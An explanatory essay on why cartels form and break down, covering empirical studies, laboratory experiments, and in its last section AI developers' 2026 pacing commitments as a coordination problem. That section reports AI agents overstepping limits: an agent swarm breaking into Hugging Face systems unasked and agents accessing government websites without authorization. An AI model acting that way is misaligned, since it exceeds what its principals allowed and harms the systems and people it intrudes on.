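For their 2010 study, Levenstein and Suslow collected 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. The cartels lasted 8.1 years on average. The authorities ended 49 without a voluntary confession, and confessions ended 17. Only 13 are known to have ended before the authorities stepped in, six mainly because members cheated and seven because outside producers grew.

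Levenstein and Suslow ran a separate analysis of what led cartels to end by their members' own choice, including by confession. The table gives some of their hazard ratios, with 95% ranges calculated from the published test statistics.

| Condition | Hazard ratio | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| American recession during the year | 2.2 | 0.8 to 6.4 |
| World growth one percentage point higher | 1.1 | 0.6 to 2.0 |
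| A member can't cover its interest payments | 3.4 | 1.2 to 9.9 |
| The cartel has a plan for compensating members who sell too little | 0.14 | 0.03 to 0.6 |
| Members have retaliated against cheating | 4.1 | 1.2 to 14 |

Levenstein and Suslow conclude that the business cycle had no significant effect on breakups. But they could use only 29 of the breakups to estimate the effect of recessions, which might have made breakups anywhere from slightly less likely to six times as likely, so the study doesn't rule out a large effect.

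They also tested whether cartels ended more often when world output was above or below its long-run trend, as a measure of demand changes that firms might not have expected. Breakups were more likely when output was above trend, the opposite of what Green and Porter's model implies, though the result is of borderline statistical significance. Since recessions begin at the peak of the cycle, output is often still above trend when one starts. Breakups could therefore be more common both in recessions and above trend because collusion is hardest to sustain when demand is high and about to fall, as in Haltiwanger and Harrington's model. The sample has so few breakups that this is only weak evidence for that explanation.

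The estimate for members in financial trouble is firmer and agrees with Busse's finding for airlines. The result for retaliation is harder to interpret. Levenstein and Suslow recorded whether a cartel had ever retaliated, so the result may simply reflect more retaliation in cartels that were already failing.

A larger sample gave no more support to either side. Levenstein and Suslow (2015), in *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, identified 524 cartels that the US Department of Justice prosecuted between 1961 and 2013, and had enough data on 247 to study their breakup. This period included more severe recessions than the earlier study's. Levenstein and Suslow found no relationship between the business cycle and breakups, whether they measured the cycle by recessions or by how far output was from its trend.

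Breakups were more common when real interest rates were high, as Dal Bó's model predicts. However, the authorities ended many of the cartels in this sample, and the cause of each breakup is unknown. Prosecutors broke up many local cartels in the 1980s, when real interest rates happened to be high, so those prosecutions could explain some of the apparent effect of interest rates.

### When cartels form

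Levenstein and Suslow counted how many of the American cartels formed each year in each broad sector and found no significant link with the business cycle, although people who follow competition policy often say that recessions produce cartels. Fewer cartels formed in industries where firms were more heavily indebted.

Prices often fall before a cartel forms, but Levenstein and Suslow point out that the fall is usually caused by new competitors or the joining of previously separate markets, rather than by weak demand. The American export cartels that Dick studied tended to form in growing markets, but Swiss dye makers formed a cartel in the downturn after the First World War. Nicolas Schmitt and Rolf Weder explain this by the high cost of entering the industry. In good times, a cartel's high prices would have attracted new firms, but in a slump nobody could expect to recover the cost of a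 new plant.

The theories in this field explain what price colluding firms can sustain, but they explain little about why firms that competed last year would start to collude. Vitamin makers, for example, started to collude when demand was growing steadily but they were blaming one another for aggressive price cuts. In the summer of 1989, managers from Roche, BASF and Rhône-Poulenc met in Switzerland to end the price cuts.

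### Why the vitamin C cartel collapsed first

Roche, a Swiss drug company, organised cartels in 16 vitamin products with 20 other firms. Six collapsed in 1994 or 1995, while the other ten lasted until prosecutors pursued them at the end of the decade. Igami and Sugaya (2021), in *Measuring the Incentive to Collude*, used court records to work out why the vitamin C cartel collapsed early and those for vitamins A and E and beta carotene did not.

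Roche, Takeda, E. Merck and BASF ran the vitamin C cartel from January 1991 to August 1995. Each was allotted a fixed percentage of the cartel's total sales, based on its market share before the cartel began. Their managers met every three months and checked one another's sales reports against government trade statistics. A firm that sold more than its share could therefore expect about three months of extra profit before the others found out.

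Igami and Sugaya turned the incentive constraint into a calculation for real firms:

1. They estimated how much vitamin C buyers would take at each price, using years in which the firms had competed.
2. They inferred each firm's cost from its sales in those years. Roche was the cheapest producer, and the others' costs were about $3 to $5 a kilogram higher, when the price was between $9 and $18.
3. For every month, they calculated what each firm would earn by keeping to its quota, by cheating, and by competing in output.
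4. They compared the value of keeping to the quota for good with the value of cheating for three months and competing ever after.

The cartel is stable only if every member prefers keeping its quota to cheating, now and at every later date the members can foresee. If they all know that one of them will cheat in two years, the agreement has a known end and collapses immediately.

By this measure, the three long-lived cartels were never at risk of collapse during the 1990s. In the vitamin C cartel, the incentive to collude shrank each year and probably turned negative in 1995, when the cartel collapsed. Roche went from having the least reason to cheat of any member at the start to having the most by 1995.

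The reason was unequal costs combined with fixed shares. Suppose two firms can sell Q units at a price of 24 − Q, and one has no costs while the other spends 3 per unit. If they compete in output, the low-cost firm sells 9 units and earns 81, while the other sells 6 units. A cartel that keeps their shares at 60% and 40% and charges 12 raises the low-cost firm's profit to 86.4. If outside producers then take 9 units of demand at every price, the cartel can sell Q units at only 15 − Q. Competition would now give the low-cost firm two thirds of the remaining sales and a profit of 36. The cartel still gives it 60%, so it earns only 33.75 even at 7.5, the cartel price that is best for it. It would rather compete, however patient it is. If the firms had equal costs and shares, both would still prefer the cartel.

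In vitamin C, the outside producers were Chinese. Their government had begun to encourage production, and more than 20 firms had entered by 1995. The cartel kept underestimating them, and it set its 1995 quotas on the assumption that Chinese output would stop growing. Demand for vitamin C also weakened after 1994. Igami and Sugaya calculated that the cartel could have survived the Chinese expansion if demand had kept up, or the weaker demand if Chinese output had stopped growing in 1994. In their main model, Roche's incentive to collude turned negative only when both changes occurred. Sugaya said in Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Collusion Course* that collusion is hard to sustain when the future looks poor.

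These results depend on an assumption about how patient the firms were. Igami and Sugaya used a discount factor of 0.8 per year, which corresponds to an interest rate of 25%. They defend it as realistic because it includes the risk of the cartel ending for outside reasons, and because the managers ran single divisions. But they report that a lower discount factor would make the vitamin C cartel unstable almost from the beginning, and that a higher one could make it stable throughout. The choice of discount factor therefore partly determines the calculated date of the collapse. The contrast with the other three vitamins is better evidence, since the same discount factor makes those cartels stable by a comfortable margin.

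Another assumption of the model is that the firms foresaw changes in demand but not the growth of Chinese supply. If they had foreseen both, the cartel would never have started. The case therefore supports the view that a poor outlook weakens collusion. Much of the damage came from an unexpected increase in supply, and the temporary boom in Rotemberg and Saloner's theory played no part.

New quotas might have kept Roche in the cartel, but the largest members had resisted any change because they feared endless bargaining. When Takeda called it unreasonable to keep everyone at their 1990 shares, Roche warned that cutting the others' quotas would make BASF and Merck leave the cartel and bring down prices. The German cement cartel had the same problem with shares that no longer matched its members' plants.

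### What the bromine price wars were for

American and German producers of bromine, a chemical then used in medicines and photography, colluded for most of the period from 1885 to 1914. Levenstein (1996), in *Do Price Wars Facilitate Collusion?*, used their letters and contracts, which show their reasons for cutting prices, to find the causes of six price wars. Some were "monitoring" wars, which began because firms couldn't tell whether others had kept to the agreement. The rest were "bargaining" wars over its terms.

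| Price war | What set it off | Weeks | Fall in price | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1886–87 | German firms tried to force the Americans out of Europe | 22 | 6% | Bargaining |
| 1888 | German firms believed the Americans were exporting to Europe | 12 | 4% | Monitoring |
| 1891–92 | Members disagreed over the terms of a new pool | 82 | 39% | Bargaining |
| 1902 | Dow, an American producer, signed with distributors outside the pool | 6 | 43% | Monitoring |
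| 1903 | Distributors refused a price rise that Dow wanted | 21 | None | Bargaining |
| 1905–08 | German firms responded to Dow's entry into Europe | 201 | 57% | Bargaining |

None of the six price wars began with a boom or a slump in demand. The two monitoring wars are at least related to Green and Porter's explanation. Levenstein describes them as short and mild, though the price fell 43% during the six-week war of 1902.

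In the bargaining wars, it was clear who had broken the agreement. In 1887 and 1891, firms publicly announced that they would violate it because they wanted better terms. A price war could also show rivals how strong a firm was. Dow's rivals were reluctant to believe that its costs were low until it had sold at low prices for several years. They then reached a stable agreement with Dow.

The firms' letters show that the threat of a price war was still a crucial reason to cooperate, consistent with the theory. But as the producers gained experience, they collected more information about one another and found other punishments, so they needed price wars less. The modern cartels in Levenstein and Suslow's 2010 study seem to have learned to do the same. About a third of them had rules for compensation, usually requiring a firm that had sold too much to buy from those that had sold too little,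 while only 19% are known to have retaliated against a cheat.

The American railroad cartel of the 1880s, which shared out freight from Chicago to the East Coast, is the classic case for testing theories of price wars. Rotemberg and Saloner argued that its price wars came in years of high demand, when the railroads carried a lot of grain. But low rates would themselves have attracted grain that otherwise went by ship across the Great Lakes. Ellison tested their argument in 1994 and found that unexpected changes in demand set off the wars, with little sign that the predictable cycle mattered. Mariuzzo and Walsh (2009), in *Corn Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee (1880-1886)*, added weekly grain prices to the data and also found that unexpected shocks, here to the grain market, made the cartel unstable. Predictable changes in demand do seem to have affected how much the cartel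 could charge while it was stable, because its markups followed Haltiwanger and Harrington's pattern and, at equal demand, were lower during long declines.

### Production wars among oil exporters

Oil is the best-known case of collusion failing in slumps. Bernhardt and Rastad say that OPEC's two largest production wars, in 1986 and 1997, came when demand was extremely low. That fits 1986 better than 1997, when demand was closer to a peak than to a trough. World oil consumption was still growing in 1997, and the Asian financial crisis had just begun.

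The price war of March 2020 clearly came in a slump. OPEC, Russia and several other exporters had been restricting output together since 2017 as OPEC+. As the coronavirus pandemic spread, Saudi Arabia pressed for a further cut, and Russia refused. Within days, Saudi Arabia slashed its export prices and said it would pump far more oil. On 9 March the price of Brent crude, the international benchmark, fell by about a quarter. Demand was already low and likely to fall further, and Saudi Arabia had idle capacity. These conditions fit most of the models in which collusion breaks down in slumps, but not Rotemberg and Saloner's model.

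But on 12 April, while the slump was getting worse, the exporters restored their agreement and promised to cut output by 9.7 million barrels a day, about a tenth of world supply. Low demand alone can't explain both the breakdown in March and the much larger cut in April. The exporters had quarrelled over how much each side should give up, and Saudi Arabia announced its increase openly, so the breakdown looks more like one of the bromine industry's bargaining wars than like secret cheating. The fall in demand had made the old limits too generous, so the members had to negotiate new ones. After prices collapsed, they could see how much they would lose without an agreement.

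A large boom can also make quotas outdated, which may be why Suslow found that swings in either direction shortened cartels' lives. Outdated quotas would also explain why cartels with a compensation plan lasted longer, since they had agreed in advance what to do when sales didn't match the quotas.

Over the next five years, OPEC+ changed its limits many times without another such price war. It relaxed them as demand recovered and tightened them again in 2022 and 2023. Iraq and Kazakhstan repeatedly produced more than their quotas, and the group asked them to make up for it with extra cuts later. In 2025 eight members raised their output in monthly steps, although many forecasters expected an oil surplus. They then agreed to pause the increases for the first three months of 2026. The increases put downward pressure on prices, but the eight members had agreed on them, so they were not a breakdown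 like the one in March 2020.

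## Laboratory experiments with changing stakes

The oil exporters' breakdown in March 2020 had several possible causes, and nobody can rerun that month with only one of them changed. An experimenter can come close to this in a laboratory, where players act as firms and earn real money. The experimenter controls how demand moves, what the players know about it, and whether they can see each other's choices.

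The experimenter also sets the discount factor, which Igami and Sugaya had to assume for the vitamin makers. Experimenters usually do this by ending the game at random, so a 25% chance of stopping after each round gives a discount factor of 0.75. The payoffs are known too, so an economist can calculate the incentive constraint exactly and check whether players behave as it predicts.

### Booms that players can see

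In *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion*, presented in 2008, Rojas used an experiment with 464 participants to compare Rotemberg and Saloner's model with Green and Porter's. Participants played in pairs, and in each round each player chose either a low output (restricting, as a loyal cartel member would) or a high output (expanding). Demand varied at random from round to round. The table gives the payoffs in the first version of the game, where ten units were worth $1.

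| Demand (probability) | Each, if both restrict | Cheat / loyal player, if one expands | Each, if both expand | Gain from cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (20%) | 26 | 43 / 7.5 | 12.5 | 17 |
| Medium (60%) | 7.5 | 12.5 / 2.1 | 3.5 | 5 |
| Low (20%) | 2.1 | 3.5 / 0.6 | 1 | 1.4 |

If both players always restrict, each earns an average of 10.12 a round, compared with 4.8 if both always expand. A player who cheats therefore loses an average of 5.32 in every later round. At a discount factor of 0.75, that loss is worth 15.96 today, slightly less than the 17 a player can gain by cheating when demand is high, so the pair can't collude in booms. They can still collude in the other two states. A player who cheats then loses an average of 2.62 in every later round, worth 7.86 today, which is enough to deter cheating in those states.

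In the second version, Rojas made restricting more rewarding. Two players who both restricted earned 31, 9 or 2.5, depending on demand, while a player who cheated earned the same as before. Cheating in a boom then gained a player 12 but led to a loss worth 21.9, so the pair could collude in every state.

The next table shows what pairs did when they knew the state of demand before choosing and could see each other's past choices, as in Rotemberg and Saloner's model.

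| Demand | First version: both restricted | First version: both expanded | Second version: both restricted | Second version: both expanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 43% | 42% | 67% | 20% |
| Medium | 56% | 22% | 73% | 15% |
| Low | 59% | 21% | 77% | 10% |

Pairs colluded least in booms in both versions. The collusion rate was 13 percentage points lower under high demand than under medium demand in the first version, and 6 points lower in the second, where collusion should survive according to the theory. Harrington (2008), in *Christian Rojas' "The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion"*, called the support for Rotemberg and Saloner "solid", although he co-wrote the rival model, in which falling demand threatens collusion. In the published article, *The Role of Demand Information and Monitoring on Tacit Collusion*, Rojas (2012) reports that collusion fell dramatically when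 players expected unusually large demand, then returned to high levels.

The 2008 figures are less dramatic. In the first version, pairs in a boom were about as likely to collude as to compete. A forecast that both players restrict except in booms, when both expand, matches 54% of the outcomes, compared with 51% for a forecast that both always restrict.

Collusion declined over the course of each session, as Harrington pointed out, but that decline can't explain why pairs colluded less in booms than at medium demand. In the sequence of demand that the main sessions used, the average boom came in round 17 and the average medium round was round 18. The decline might explain the small difference between medium and low demand, since the low rounds came about three rounds earlier than the medium rounds on average.

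### Players gave up collusion they could have kept

The game could end at random only after round 30. The players knew it would continue until then, so for most of the session they had more to lose by cheating than calculated above. Harrington asked whether this made collusion possible in early booms even in the first version.

Players who cared only about their own earnings could have colluded in five of the six booms in the main sequence. Suppose a boom arrives in round 25. Five more rounds are certain, and the players can expect an average of three more after those. Even if they expect no collusion in later booms, a player who cheats now loses 2.62 in each of these eight rounds, or about 21 in total, which is more than the gain of 17. The loss exceeds the gain for every boom up to round 26, and five of the six came before then.

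Rojas's result therefore supports the direction of Rotemberg and Saloner's prediction more than the exact condition behind it. Players may have given the current prize more weight than the constraint does, or they may not have trusted their partners. A player who wrongly trusts a partner also loses more in a boom. In the first version, a player who restricts while the other expands earns 7.5 in a boom instead of the 12.5 from expanding too, a loss of 5. At medium demand, the loss is only 1.4. The incentive constraint leaves out this risk because it assumes that each player is sure the other will keep to the agreement. Real firms can rarely be that sure, so a boom might make collusion harder even for firms patient enough to satisfy the constraint.

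### When demand or the rival is hidden

Rojas ran two other treatments. In one, players saw each other's choices but learned the state of demand only after choosing. In the other, they also couldn't see their partner's choice and had to infer it from the price, as in Green and Porter's model.

| What players could see | Both restricted, first version | Both restricted, second version |
|---|---|---|
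| Demand in advance, and the partner's past choices | 51% | 71% |
| The partner's past choices, with demand revealed afterwards | 59% | 71% |
| Only the price | 31% | 41% |

Hiding demand in advance helped collusion in the first version and made no difference in the second, as theory predicts. Players who don't know that a boom has arrived can't time their cheating to coincide with it. In the first version, the average gain from cheating is then 6.68, well below the loss of 15.96, and the discount factor needed for full collusion falls from 0.76 to 0.56. In the second version, players could already collude in every state, so hiding demand couldn't help. A boom therefore harms collusion most when firms recognise it before they have to act.

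The evidence on monitoring and information about demand is less settled than the result for booms. In 2008, Rojas concluded that monitoring mattered most and that less information about demand might increase collusion. But the 2012 article concluded that information about demand might help collusion more than monitoring does, especially among experienced players.

The treatment with hidden choices recreated the uncertainty firms face in Green and Porter's model. In the second version, a player who restricted and earned 2.5 couldn't tell whether the partner had also restricted and demand was low, or the partner had cheated and demand was medium. In theory, the pair could deal with this by expanding for three rounds after a bad price and then cooperating again.

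Players cooperated less in the rounds when the model called for a price war. However, never forgiving and waiting for a high price before cooperating again both fitted their choices better than a three-round punishment. Harrington called the support for Green and Porter "problematic" and asked whether the general decline in collusion towards the end of the session had made endless punishment look more common than it was. Either way, the players didn't produce the short price wars and quick recoveries that the model predicts.

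### Cooperation as a habit

Each of Rojas's payoff tables is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Kloosterman (2019), in *Cooperation in stochastic games*, studied a prisoner's dilemma that continued indefinitely and had a random element, which made beliefs about the future important for cooperation. Those beliefs should have been enough to sustain cooperation in some treatments but not in others.

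Once players had enough experience, they cooperated more in the treatments where the theory predicts more cooperation, so the outlook mattered. Kloosterman also found some evidence that players switched between cooperation and defection as the theory predicts, but stronger evidence that they reacted to earlier rounds. In particular, they kept cooperating in games where no threat of later punishment should have been enough to sustain cooperation.

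In Rotemberg and Saloner's model, past behaviour matters only if someone has cheated, but Kloosterman's players seem to have treated a record of cooperation as a reason to keep cooperating. If managers do the same, a cartel with a good record could survive a boom that would break it in the model. The same habit would make a lapse more damaging, because players who have stopped cooperating may not start again when the temptation passes.

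Players in the early booms of Rojas's experiment colluded less than the incentive constraint allowed, while those in Kloosterman's cooperated even when it predicted they wouldn't. The constraint seems better at predicting which conditions make cooperation more likely than the exact point where cooperation fails.

### More collusion in a dying market

Rojas's experiment varied the current level of demand, while *Collusion in growing and shrinking markets* (Abbink and Brandts, 2009) varied whether demand grew or shrank. Pairs of players competed on price in a market that changed at a constant rate, and the growing and shrinking markets went through the same levels of demand in opposite order. Abbink and Brandts also made the best collusive price obvious, so difficulty finding it couldn't explain a failure to collude.

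In theory, with those example rates and no fixed end, two firms need a discount factor of at least 0.4 to collude in the growing market and at least 0.625 in the shrinking one.

Abbink and Brandts found the opposite, with players colluding significantly more when demand was shrinking. The researchers suggest that players avoided price wars because they could see that profits would soon disappear and didn't want to waste the little time they had left to earn them. This is a conjecture, since the experiment didn't test the players' reasons.

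A known end to the game could also produce such a result, because players often stop cooperating shortly before it. In a ten-round market that grows by 25% a round, the last round brings 22% of the total profit, compared with 3% in the reversed market. Players who cooperate in every round but the last would therefore lose much more of the possible collusive profit in the growing market, although they cooperate for nine rounds in both.

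The finding is still hard to reconcile with either Haltiwanger and Harrington's theory or the older view that slumps cause price wars. But a steadily shrinking market differs from a recession. Firms in a recession usually expect a recovery, and many have debts to pay or idle plants, as Readymix did when the German cement cartel broke up. An experiment that varies only the direction of demand can't show how much these pressures matter.

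### From students to firms

The prizes in these games are small. In the first version of Rojas's game, cheating in a boom gained a player $1.70, compared with 50 cents at medium demand. The theory depends on the ratio between these gains, but people may reason differently when their company or their job is at risk. A manager might calculate more carefully than a student, which would bring behaviour closer to the incentive constraint. But a manager might also give less weight to the future if their bonus depends on this year's sales.

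Rojas ran the early sessions with undergraduates who earned about $25 each. He acknowledged the limits of using students and cited earlier research on them as subjects. He also used a separate version of the game to test whether dislike of risk explained the results. Neither step makes up for how short the game was. The players met for 33 rounds in one sitting, while the German cement producers colluded for at least a decade and had time to learn one another's habits.

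Rojas's experiment is also limited because its players could choose between only two outputs. They couldn't respond to a boom by colluding partway, as firms do in the main version of Rotemberg and Saloner's model. Collusion was all or nothing, so the experiment probably produced more outright breakdowns than a market where firms can adjust their prices by small amounts.

Communication may matter more than any of this. Before playing, Rojas's subjects could send each other messages from a fixed list, which is why Harrington called their collusion "pseudo-tacit". Members of a real cartel can talk whenever they like, so they can agree on a lower price for the next boom, explain a bad month, or settle a dispute before it turns into a price war. *Explicit vs. tacit collusion* (Fonseca and Normann, 2012) compared experimental markets with and without communication and found that players who could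 talk earned higher profits. It didn't study changes in demand, so it doesn't show whether talking helps most in booms. Harrington suspected that talking helps most when firms can't observe one another, and proposed running the same games with and without messages to find out.

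## AI developers in 2026: promises to slow down while capabilities jumped

Cartel members usually have to talk in secret, but in 2026 the companies building the most advanced AI models publicly discussed slowing down, through policies, essays and an accord at the White House. They wanted time to make AI safer, not higher prices, so this wasn't collusion in the ordinary sense. But as in a cartel, each company could gain by pressing on while the others waited. The year also brought a capability jump, a sudden large rise in what AI models can do.

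### What Anthropic promised in February

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. On 24 February, it replaced this promise with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The new promises to delay apply only if stated conditions hold.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
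| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of that kind | To match or exceed those competitors' reduction of risk, and to delay until it can |
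| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safety measure, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

A model is highly capable, for this purpose, if it could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one.

Anthropic's commitments to delay don't cover a close race in which at least one competitor has weak safeguards, because it then has neither a significant lead nor uniformly careful competitors. Even with a lead, its promised delay is limited. If Anthropic were four months ahead and needed six months to make a model safe, the policy would let it resume after four months at most, with the work unfinished. Anthropic also judges for itself which situation it is in, and concedes that it will often lack the information to be sure.

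Anthropic's main reason for the change was that one company can't make the whole industry safe. It argued that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic (2026) also wrote that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which weakened the case for asking others to act. It complained that governments had moved slowly and said some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible without collective action.

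Some promises remained unconditional. Anthropic said it would keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons and publish a risk report every three to six months. If it justifies going ahead partly by pointing to risks that other developers create anyway, it must compare itself with them in the report. If that argument plays a major role, Anthropic's board and a separate oversight trust must both approve the report.

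OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already attached a different kind of condition to their own policies, based on what other developers did. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would publicly acknowledge the adjustment. Google DeepMind was vaguer in its February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, writing that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones.

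The difference matters when nobody knows what competitors are doing. OpenAI's requirements, as worded in 2025, stay in force until it confirms that a competitor has changed the risks, whereas Anthropic's promise to delay takes effect only once it has good evidence about its competitors.

### From a staff statement to a White House accord

That summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into computer systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. After the attack, on 28 July, employees of leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,171 signatories at one count, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 a few days after publication.

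The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development, since every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They did not promise to slow down or ask their employers to. They included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Leo Gao of OpenAI added in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman of Thinking Machines, another AI company, hoped developers would start designing the tools before the government got involved.

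In August, OpenAI said it had paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack and was tightening its security. According to Fortune (2026), it presented the pause as evidence that it was "pacing model development". Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wanted the industry to start building tools to coordinate such pacing between companies and countries. He also said OpenAI's new model, Astra, had met the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and he took this as a sign that new models would do unprecedented things.

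On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further than the July statement, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models' capabilities. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors. He also worried that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet.

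He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Now, he argued, an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
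2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed on its own to only the first step, which makes a slowdown easier to verify but does not cause one. Amodei said that some useful forms of coordination in the second step were "legally challenging" and would need government support. South African cement producers had needed a legal exemption to limit their sales together, and AI developers that agree to slow down may also run into trouble with competition law.

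Within hours, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed the general direction. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), Altman admitted that a shift towards safety would have drawbacks but thought them worth accepting to maintain confidence in American AI companies. Kanchwala reported in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman backed independent auditors and shared standards but said that pacing did not mean stopping.

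On 21 September, OpenAI called for common measurements and incident reporting in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. The first goal it listed for itself there was to navigate the next period of progress by building an automated AI researcher, which is the kind of progress Amodei wanted to limit. OpenAI reasoned that such a system could also help with safety research, and said it would look for ways to keep people involved in the process.

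Six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. Amodei (2026) later wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the accord advocated steps similar to his proposal for outside evaluators. Agreeing on a pace was harder. In October, Altman described to OpenAI's staff three proposals the industry had discussed, and The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that the company would soon discover how hard it was to get every leading developer to agree.

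### Pauses and releases that autumn

That autumn, in the week before the accord, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models and said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. It had just disclosed that some of its agents had exceeded their instructions, for example by accessing government websites without authorization.

On 28 September, OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on unauthorized behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

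But the companies kept releasing stronger models. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber in early November with a "critical" cybersecurity rating, according to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026). By the end of the month, customers could also use OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

In September, OpenAI ruled out going public in 2026, citing concerns about AI safety. Curry (2026), in *OpenAI's 2026 IPO Delay*, pointed out that this might leave more room for Anthropic's offering. Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised about $81 billion in the largest IPO on record.

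### The measures of 30 November

Eleven days later, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, when it learns to predict enormous amounts of text. The delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if necessary. Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend) and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it.

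Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day wait between finishing training a model that "advances the frontier" and using it in research to improve the capabilities of later models. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called the wait a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better versions of themselves without human guidance. Yicai adds that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and had found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

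Amodei still rejected a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He wanted Congress to require risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators, a limit on the speed of self-improvement and a managed pace for the industry. Anthropic meant its own measures to show that it believed in these principles.

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, later the same day. The company called it imperative to keep building smarter AI but accepted that there should be limits on how far superintelligence (AI much more capable than people) exceeds human abilities. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI argued that shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind.

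OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and had published its own scores the week before. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used those scores to calculate that OpenAI's prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. So OpenAI proposed the limit when its models were improving unusually fast on that measure. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

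### Is six weeks a long time?

Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of Anthropic's lead over a competitor three months behind, and about 15% of its lead over a Chinese developer nine months behind. These figures assume that competitors continue at full speed and that starting pretraining six weeks late delays the finished model by six weeks.

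Neither assumption is certain. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the news on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One commenter asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and moved its computers to the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. A third, Roger Dearnaley, thought that OpenAI had slowed down by a similar amount that autumn because of its safety problems, which would make Anthropic's relative loss small. He still considered Anthropic's measures a sacrifice, mainly because it was moving researchers from capabilities to safety.

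The 14-day wait is probably a smaller burden. If Anthropic finished a frontier model every three months, it would be waiting about 15% of the time, but its researchers could keep using the previous model during each wait.

Some critics thought the measures far too small. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which studies how AI might develop, called the essay a step in the right direction. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Because this was far longer than the American lead over China, Lifland thought it would probably require an international agreement. Lifland wanted companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and to resume if negotiations failed, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead.

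Amodei responds to such criticism by pointing to what he calls a race to the top, in which a successful company adopts safer practices and its competitors copy them to attract staff and customers. He says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join, and that those companies then take more interest in those practices. He also concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that leading speeds up the whole field.

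In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) seized on that concession. He argued that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to lead the race on safety, which encourages others to join both races. This is a bad trade if even the safest company's standards are inadequate, as Mowshowitz believes they are. A company could also set a good example from second place. However, Mowshowitz agreed with much of Amodei's legislative plan and accepted that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the short term.

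The investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, criticised Amodei from the opposite side. In August, before either essay, Sacks said that Amodei wanted "a DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that license drivers and register cars. Kahn (2026) replied that many industries thrive despite safety regulation. Sacks was objecting to regulation, which is a separate issue from whether a company should slow down voluntarily.

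### What each step cost

A promise to slow down requires little sacrifice until its conditions arise, and even an actual pause may require little if the company had to stop anyway. The table separates promises from actual pauses and gives the evidence of any sacrifice.

| Step | Promise or act | Evidence that it was costly |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's conditional commitments, February | Promise | None unless a condition is met |
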